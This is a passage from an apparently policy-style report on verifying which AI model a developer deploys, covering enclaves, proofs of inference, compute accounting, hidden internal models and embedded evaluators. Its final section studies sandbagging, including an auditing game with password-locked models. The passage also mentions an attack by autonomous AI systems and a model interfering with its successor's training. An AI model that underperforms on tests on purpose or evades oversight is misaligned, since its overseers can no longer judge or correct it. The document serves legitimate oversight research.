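Updates can fix some weaknesses but may not fix flaws in the hardware itself. An attestation covers the chip's firmware as well as the software above it, so a verifier can refuse any version with a known flaw until the owner installs an update. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating the test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This strengthens the evidence about the model but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the weights or the questions.

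Physical security can make up for some of what the chips lack. Inspectors could seal the servers and monitor them with cameras, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. A company that wanted to tamper with its own chips would also have to involve employees, who might report it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips built for this kind of inspection. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could read it, sign statements about it and encrypt it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would wipe the signing keys and could also destroy the AI chip. The processor could report which model is running or enforce a rule, such as decrypting a particular model only on approved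 machines with certain safeguards switched on.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible but concede that early ones may be less secure. The device would have to resist attackers with the resources of a state, and the parties would also have to monitor the factories, since someone could insert a compromised component before the enclosure is sealed. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but neither work describes a finished product.

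The proposal's most important feature, which comes from arms control, is that both sides must be able to trust the measuring equipment. An inspector fears that the host has rigged the device to falsely show compliance, and the host fears that the device will spy on it. The information barriers designed for nuclear warheads face the same central difficulty. Petrie and colleagues would make the whole design open so that every party could examine it. The companies that make today's enclaves keep much of the design secret.

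CAISI and an American developer may both accept NVIDIA, which built the chip, as a third party. Google, however, designs many of the chips that run its Gemini models. If one of those chips signed a statement about a Gemini model, Google would have made both the model and the hardware that measured it. China would have similar doubts about any American chip, however well it worked.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

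A mathematical proof can remove the need to trust the chip maker. The developer first commits to the model's weights. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that the committed model produced that text from the given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof shows the verifier that this is true without revealing anything else about the weights.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking a multiplication is much easier than doing it. Suppose a developer says that matrix C is the product of A and B, each with n rows and n columns. The verifier picks a list r of n random numbers and checks whether

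A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying the matrices the usual way takes about n³ steps, while this check takes about 3n². If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides still agree for at most one in p choices of r, where p is the number of values each entry can take.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) builds on the sumcheck protocol, a related but more elaborate check in which the verifier doesn't need to see the matrices. The prover answers a series of random challenges that reduce a claim about the whole calculation to claims about a few numbers the prover has committed to. A hash function generates the challenges, so the two sides don't have to be online together. Steps that aren't multiplications, such as rounding, are checked against tables of permitted inputs and outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance of accepting a false proof is about one in 10³¹.

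These proofs need exact arithmetic, but AI chips normally use floating-point numbers, which they round after every step. For example, if a chip using 32-bit floating-point numbers starts with 100 million, adds 1 and then subtracts 100 million, it gets 0. If it subtracts before adding, it gets 1. AI chips change the order of operations depending on their workload, so the same model can give slightly different results. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole numbers and fixes every rounding rule in advance.

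The converted model is a little worse than the original. The converted version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, predicted the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A developer would have to serve the converted model to the public, and CAISI would have to test that same model, because an answer from the original often couldn't be proved.

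The time needed to generate these proofs has fallen quickly. The older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg could prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proving a request of that length costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof is about 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

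Sable is unsuitable for a secret model, however, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released as open source in November 2026, hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists the secret substitution of another model among the problems FlashProve could solve, and suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The demonstration used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. According to Solberg, one NVIDIA H100 chip can prove about 111 tokens per second, and each proof is about 19 MB. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE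 models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

FlashProve works with a large model, but its checks are limited. By default, each proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of a 1,024-token passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Neither setting checks the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots make, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a complete one. Anthropic's team proved the protocol correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but only tested the programs that implement the protocol. These details come mostly from Solberg, who was presenting a rival system but credits FlashProve with much smaller proofs and a far larger model.

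A government doesn't need proof of every answer, which would be impractical at this cost for a popular service. It could send questions through ordinary accounts, save the answers, and only then ask the developer to prove a random selection. It would again need 299 checks for a 95% chance of catching a substitute model that writes 1% of the answers. At Sable's prices, those checks would cost about $19. FlashProve would take about 46 minutes on one H100 to prove 299 passages of 1,024 tokens.

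Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve and older systems such as zkLLM prove claims about a converted version of the model, while companies serve the ordinary version. Song proposes leaving the service unchanged. Software records intermediate results while the model generates text, and the developer later proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within normal rounding error.

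The number of steps to check depends on how much cheating the government will tolerate. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

Song sets σ at 0.5 by default and makes 315 checks, 105 in each of three groups. This is far more than a single honest attempt would need, because Song assumes that a cheat might retry the proof up to 2⁶⁴ times, hoping for a lucky selection. Lowering σ to 0.1 raises the number of checks to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

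At the default setting, a developer could get just under half of every reply's tokens from another model and still pass. Song argues that realistic substitutions are cruder, because a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly every step wrong. This is convincing for a company trying to save money, but one hiding a change from a government might accept the expense of running two models side by side. The prototype is also small so far, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. The rounding limits caused no false alarms in almost four million checks of honest computation on five models.

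*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that also checks a sample of the computation. Committing cryptographically to a full record of a calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, and a user could check the sample in about 12 milliseconds. But the proof includes the weights used in the sampled steps, so a company with a secret model would reveal parts of it.

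These proofs cover only the answers that someone asked the developer to prove. Sable also covers only the model. If a filter blocks an answer before the user sees it, there is nothing to prove, so a government interested in safeguards would need other evidence that the filter is the one it tested.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

If a government can get the committed weights onto a computer it trusts, it can check the model with less computation by running it on the same prompts and seeing whether the results agree. Generating an answer takes one pass through the model for each token, but a checker who already has the finished text can process all its tokens in a single pass.

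*TOPLOC* (2025) describes one way to check which model is running. As the model writes, the provider's software stores short fingerprints of its activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model. The checker repeats the calculation and compares fingerprints. The fingerprints are designed to tolerate the small numerical differences between types of chip, which would make ordinary hashes fail to match. In the developers' tests, the method detected every altered model, prompt and level of precision, with no false alarms, even when the provider and the checker used different hardware. These results don't show that the error rate is zero, particularly against a provider that has studied the method and is trying to beat it.

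*DiFR* handles the rounding problem with a statistical test. The provider declares a full specification, including the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed that fixes the random choices. The checker starts by assuming that the provider followed the specification and that any differences are harmless rounding. The checker then runs the model on each prompt and answer and calculates how far the answer departs from what the specification predicts. With the same seed, the provider and checker should choose the same token almost every time. They may occasionally disagree when two tokens are nearly tied, but a token that the right model would hardly ever choose is strong evidence of a different model or setting.

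The government has to pick at random which answers to check, and the developer must not be able to rewrite its records once it knows which were picked. Every evening, the developer could hash the day's records and put the root in the log. The next morning, the government would pick 300 entries at random. To keep customers' conversations private, the government could pick only from questions that it had itself sent from ordinary accounts.

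Song dismisses recomputation for customers of a closed service because they never have the weights, the hidden system prompt or the seed. A government could obtain all three under an access agreement. It wouldn't have to trust any hardware in the developer's data centre, so broken enclaves there wouldn't undermine the check.

But the developer would then have to trust the government's computer with its model weights, its most valuable file. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order" between rival states. Setting one up should be easier for CAISI and a company in California, and harder for AISI if the company won't send its weights to Britain. An enclave could hold the copy of the weights, but the developer would then be the one relying on the enclave to resist attack by whoever holds the machine.

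### How close working systems are

Enclaves already run some commercial AI services. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside an Intel enclave and publishes a policy specifying the approved model, serving software and system prompts. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device sends its data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and outsiders can inspect that software. Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's system as a precedent for their design.

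Apple built its system to reassure users that the company can't read their data, not to link a model to a safety test. Apple also designs the chips, so users rely on Apple's hardware to check Apple's service. Still, the system shows that a large company can run attestation and a public log for consumers, whose devices can check the service automatically.

Frontier models are harder to fit into enclaves because they run on many chips at once. When Scher and Thiergart studied the enclave feature on NVIDIA's H100, it worked with only one chip at a time. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that NVIDIA planned to support several chips at once in its next generation. Song adds that attestation designed for NVIDIA's chips doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, both of which run leading models. A developer that uses all three would need an equivalent for each to attest all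 its servers.

In a November 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart gave a "medium" feasibility rating to proving that a deployed model is the same one that was tested, and estimated that such proof was one to four years away. They considered the method solved in principle and "very close" to ready for production. They were less sure about the chips, and warned that reliable guarantees might take several more years if existing chips had unfixable flaws.

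Cryptography has advanced faster over the past two years than there was reason to expect. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, judges that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods. It also notes that developers have their own reasons to want such proof, because it would reveal tampering by an employee or intruder after a model's release.

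Deployment is further behind. None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined in spring 2026 let outsiders confirm which model was running, and Anthropic's later demonstration used another company's model. Ristea and Mavroudis attribute the delay to cost, since a large service would need suitable chips, substantial engineering and a key-management system that AI companies don't yet have. Deployment would also need the developer's active help, which a government with a voluntary agreement can request but not require. The one-year end of Scher and Thiergart's estimate has already passed. Four years still looks realistic for a first working service from a domestic company that is unlikely to attack its own chips, but it may be optimistic for one that must withstand a state willing to take the hardware apart.

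## How could a government learn of a stronger model it was never shown?

A developer could prove that the public model is the tested one and still have a better model hidden from the government. Hashes, attestations and repeated calculations all start with a model that the developer has named. The IAEA calls a declaration correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing. If a company gives CAISI one snapshot and describes it accurately, its declaration is correct, but whether it is complete depends on what other models are on the company's computers.

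### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

For years the IAEA concentrated on the correctness of states' declarations. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to safeguards on all its nuclear material. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared there. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter.

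The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. That June, a team acting on American intelligence photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons for its first uranium bomb and then largely stopped using them, so few people had thought to look for them. Counting the declared fuel more often or more precisely would not have revealed the programme.

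In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement for each country. Countries that join must also declare parts of their nuclear industry that ordinary safeguards had left out, such as uranium mines, enrichment research and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice.

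These powers don't let the agency prove that nothing is missing, but they make a secret programme harder to reconcile with the other evidence. A country that hides an enrichment plant also has to account for its ore, its imported equipment and its physicists' work. The agency compares this evidence and reaches a judgement, which can take years.

### Missile telemetry

Arms controllers have also dealt with countries that tested weapons openly but hid the results. A missile on a test flight radios measurements, known as telemetry, to its engineers, and the other side can listen in. The 1979 SALT II treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification. The Soviet Union encrypted much of it, and the Reagan administration accused it of breaking the rule. When Soviet officials asked which measurements the Americans needed, the Americans would not tell them, because the answer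 would have shown what American listening posts could pick up.

The START treaty of 1991 left much less room for dispute. It banned encrypting data from nearly all missile test flights and required each side to hand over its recordings afterward, with the information needed to interpret them. New START was weaker because it required data from at most five launches a year, and the country that launched the missiles chose which ones.

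An access agreement that asked for "relevant" test results would repeat the mistake of SALT II. The developer would decide what was relevant, and testers who objected might have to reveal what they were looking for. A rule like START's would cover the results of every internal capability test on every large model. But the United States knew when a recording was due under START because it could see the missile launch, whereas CAISI can't see when a developer runs a test, so it wouldn't know when to expect results.

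### Why testers may get less than the best model

A submitted model can be weaker than the developer's best for ordinary reasons. Testers may get an early snapshot because training is still going on when their access begins. They may get a smaller model because the largest is too expensive to sell and the company uses it mainly to help train other models. Or they may get the right model without the tools that the company's staff use with it, and with much less computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a loose estimate by the researcher Peter Wildeford that AI companies use "like 10,000x more compute" on their models than the public does.

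A company that wanted a reassuring test result could make all the same choices as one with no such motive, so its disclosures to the testers matter. Suppose two companies each submit an August snapshot while their staff already use a September one. One company discloses this and supplies its own scores for both snapshots. The other calls the August snapshot its latest model. The testers know how far behind their snapshot is only for the first company.

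Government testers may never see a model that a company uses only in-house. The access period in Executive Order 14409 is counted back from a planned release, so a model with no planned release has no access period. The order also does not require developers to tell the government that such a model exists.

Such models can do harm before any release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, discusses the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final snapshot could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. It also warns that a model with unintended aims could interfere with the training of its successor, and that the danger depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. METR, a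 nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage the risks.

Companies can show their internal models to outsiders when they want to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models at the time.

### Lists and computing accounts

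A developer could start by giving the government a list of every large model it has trained, with each model's hash, date and connected tools, and whether staff use it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. A list of models would be such a claim. The government could not tell from the list alone whether it was complete, but leaving a model off would be riskier for the developer than never mentioning the model. In the United States, knowingly giving a federal agency false information on a material point is a crime, even if the agency had no power to demand the information.

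The US Commerce Department once proposed requiring companies to report on the development of advanced models and large computing clusters. METR commented on the proposed rule in October 2024. The proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

To check a list, inspectors need to look at something harder to hide than a file. Training a frontier model from scratch occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets inspectors verify the entries. It then shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden training run. The unexplained time is

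U = N × t − V

where N is the number of chips, t is the number of hours in the period, and V is the number of chip-hours that inspectors have verified, including idle time.

A company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors verify 97% of them, about 6.5 million remain unverified. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so the unverified chip-hours allow about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just under 10²⁵, the amount of training compute at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. To bring the figure below 10²⁴, inspectors would have to verify about 99.7% of the chip-hours.

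The IAEA did something similar in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The agency used the operating records of the country's enrichment plants to estimate how much highly enriched uranium they had made, and compared the estimate with the declared stock. South Africa had kept the records and decided to cooperate, which helped a great deal.

Inspectors can verify some of the declared computing hours by repeating part of the work on a computer that both sides trust. During training, the developer would save intermediate snapshots and record their hashes in a log. Inspectors would pick a stretch at random, rerun the training from one snapshot using the recorded data, and check whether the result was close to the next snapshot. This links the finished model to a particular training run and shows roughly how much computing the run took. The log would also show whether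 the developer had submitted an old snapshot. If CAISI received the 40th snapshot and the log continued to the 55th, CAISI could ask for the later ones.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone could distinguish training from other work if a state were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to answer users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. The guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could add up the computation done across many chips and sign a statement that no model trained on them had ever used more than a certain amount, without revealing the exact amounts.

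An account of this kind covers only the chips that inspectors know about, and a company can rent more elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because several small data centres can train a model together.

A harder problem is that a model can improve without a large training run. A developer could train a declared model for a few more days on hacking problems, using less computing than the account leaves unexplained. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial, most expensive stage of training and acknowledge that governments may eventually need to monitor later stages too.

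### Employees

Hundreds of employees may know about an internal model because they use it every day. An interviewer could ask ten researchers separately which models they used last week and compare their answers with the developer's list of models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff, but METR conceded that its methods would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

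Employees can also come forward uninvited, but they may lose their jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", and they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

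Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings show why self-policing is dangerous. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, and outsiders can't tell what the researchers shared. Whoever is right, an employee who knows of an undeclared model now has a reason to hesitate before reporting it. SB 53, a 2025 California law, gave some protection to staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It also required large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which addresses the problem of undeclared models more directly than anything in the federal order.

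### Evaluators inside the company

In the autumn of 2026 two developers began to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a METR team and compared its members to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, work with Anthropic on more limited terms.

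In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like, for six people | No veto; narrow redactions |
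| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, snapshots and training data | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Snapshots, outputs and monitoring records from that run | Public, after redaction |
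| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers who analyse the models' internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some public findings |

If an evaluator came across a model the government had never seen, the evaluator's publication terms would strongly affect whether the government learned of it. Under the pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from the nonprofit Transluce will work with at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about released ones. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides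 whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain the limits of the work publicly as an essential part of the deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. So if an engineer mentioned an unlisted model to Apollo, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

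Evaluators might not be free to talk with employees over lunch. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

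*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is normal practice for software flaws, but it would be an odd rule for an undeclared model, since the developer could declare the model before the finding was published.

All five assignments concern the safety or behaviour of models. Nobody has asked these evaluators to confirm that a company has told the government about every model it has, though METR's team at Anthropic would be well placed to do it.

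### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR had already shown how much an outsider misses. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

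METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

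The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

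Mowshowitz points out that progress would look steady, apart from a single jump at Mythos, if only the public models were counted. The acceleration shows clearly only when the internal models are added, so a government office could have tested every released Claude model perfectly and still missed it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the released models are getting harder to measure.

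METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was correct, but it left out what readers would most have wanted to know, which was how close the estimate was to two and that the true figure might be higher.

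In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of the report's February edition, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied so heavily on a staff survey with too small a sample.

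Even these insiders worked under limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. That check would have been much simpler than a full computing account. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

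### What a government can find out for itself

A government has powers that METR lacks. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. Officials could also estimate a company's computing power without its help. Chip makers know how many chips they sold to it, cloud companies know what it rents, utilities know how much power its data centres draw, and satellite images show new centres under construction. This would give a rough value for N in the computing account, and CAISI could then ask the developer to explain how it used the chips.

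Tips are harder to get about domestic companies. American intelligence led the inspectors to Iraq's calutrons, but American agencies face strict legal limits on spying on American companies. Britain's AISI is in an even worse position because the companies it tests are American.

Even a government that used all these methods could fail to notice that a developer had trained a declared model a little further, or had given it better tools and a much larger computing budget. A small team could make either change without using a conspicuous number of chips. CAISI would probably hear about it only from someone who had used the improved version.

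## How can testers find abilities that a model does not show?

Even if a developer gives the government the right model and declares every other model it has, the government may still misjudge what the model can do. Suppose a model solves 2 of 20 hacking exercises. Testers cannot tell from this score alone whether the model is bad at hacking, they set it up badly, a safeguard blocked its answers, the developer arranged for it to fail, or the model held back on its own.

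### Why a score can be too low

Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and small mistakes in it can have large effects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The benchmark's standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old moves, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights and puzzles.

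OpenAI wanted a higher score and knew its software well enough to find the fault. When a government measures a model's hacking ability, the developer may prefer a low score and has less reason to point out a bad setting.

Safeguards can also hide an ability. According to OpenAI, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose each model could complete 80% of such tasks if it tried. Sol would then complete about 33% of them and Astra about 7%, and a tester who looked only at the scores would conclude that Astra was much worse at hacking. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who sends hundreds of hacking questions from an ordinary account might well be flagged, and would then be testing a stricter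 version of the model than most customers use.

Deliberate underperformance in a test is called sandbagging. A developer hoping to avoid restrictions on a launch could arrange it through hidden instructions or extra training. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could also cause something similar by accident. A failed attempt to delete dangerous knowledge may only hide it. Training a model to stop refusing may remove only the open refusals, so that the model accepts the task and then does it badly. This second accident complicates access agreements, because developers may use this kind of training to make the safeguards-removed variants that governments test.

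| Cause of the low score | Evidence that would point to it | Would it break an agreement to show the model's full ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The score rises with better tools, more time or another prompt | No, unless the developer withheld help it had promised |
| Safeguards | The transcripts contain refusals, and the score rises without the safeguards | Only if the developer had promised to remove them or misdescribed them |
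| Underperformance that the developer arranged | Hidden instructions, training records or an employee's account, along with a jump in the score after a little training | Yes |
| Underperformance by the model itself | Reasoning that discusses the test, or better work when the task doesn't look like a test | No, unless the developer knew and kept quiet |

Testers can rarely distinguish the last two causes by the model's behaviour alone. If a little training makes a model much better at hacking, they learn that the ability was already there, but not who hid it or whether anyone meant to. A government would need the training records or a witness to accuse the developer of a breach.

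### Five models and two teams

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI and the rest at Anthropic and FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

The sandbaggers were password-locked: they did badly unless the prompt contained a secret password. The password let the researchers prove that the ability was there, since a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with it on at least one test. The benign models could score no more than 5 points below the models the red team had made them from. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits, to see whether the blue team would mistake them for signs of sandbagging.

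The blue team had the models' weights and transcripts from five tests on general reasoning, programming, hacking exercises, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be benign. The team was allowed to train the models only in the last 80 of its 240 person-hours. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to the other three models, and give readable evidence for each accusation.

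| Model | What it really was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on the hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

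The blue team got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers. At the end of the first phase, the team was confident that only Cedar was fit for release.

The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts, with help from AI agents, and on trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, so the transcripts gave no sign that it was hiding abilities. Some benign models, however, did look suspicious. One AI agent was suspicious of Baobab's 49.9% score on the science questions, because a model trying to look average might aim for half. The team also distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, and they had expected a larger model to do better. Yew was actually the same model as the trusted one they were comparing it with.

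The blue team based most of its predictions in this phase on rerunning the tests with sixteen system prompts, some of them irrelevant (one type used Bible verses), and looking for sudden improvements. It made its one correct accusation this way, after Oak's score on the hacking exercises rose by 8 points. But Cedar improved less than some benign models, and the team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

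The team's most accurate tool in the first phase was the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, in this case to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes correctly gave Cedar raised scores on many of the tests. However, Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and they didn't work on Oak. The team couldn't show that the probes were really detecting deception, so it gave them little weight.

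In an earlier, easier trial round, with five simpler models and 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no benign model. Transcripts and prompts are therefore still worth checking, since a careless developer may leave obvious traces. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't hide sandbagging reliably without special training, though they give no firm assurance.

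*Did you lie?* (2026) later tried another way of questioning the models, putting eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to Cedar, Oak and several ordinary models. Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model from which the red team had made both sandbaggers, falsely confessed on three questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI made no false confessions. A confession therefore means little until testers know how often similar models confess falsely.

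*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines which answers a model picks in multiple-choice tests rather than how many it gets right. When told to do badly, Llama 3 8B mostly chose answers by their position in the list. Shuffling the options can expose this habit even if the overall score looks plausible. But according to the paper, a model that imitated a weaker one well enough could also copy its pattern of choices.

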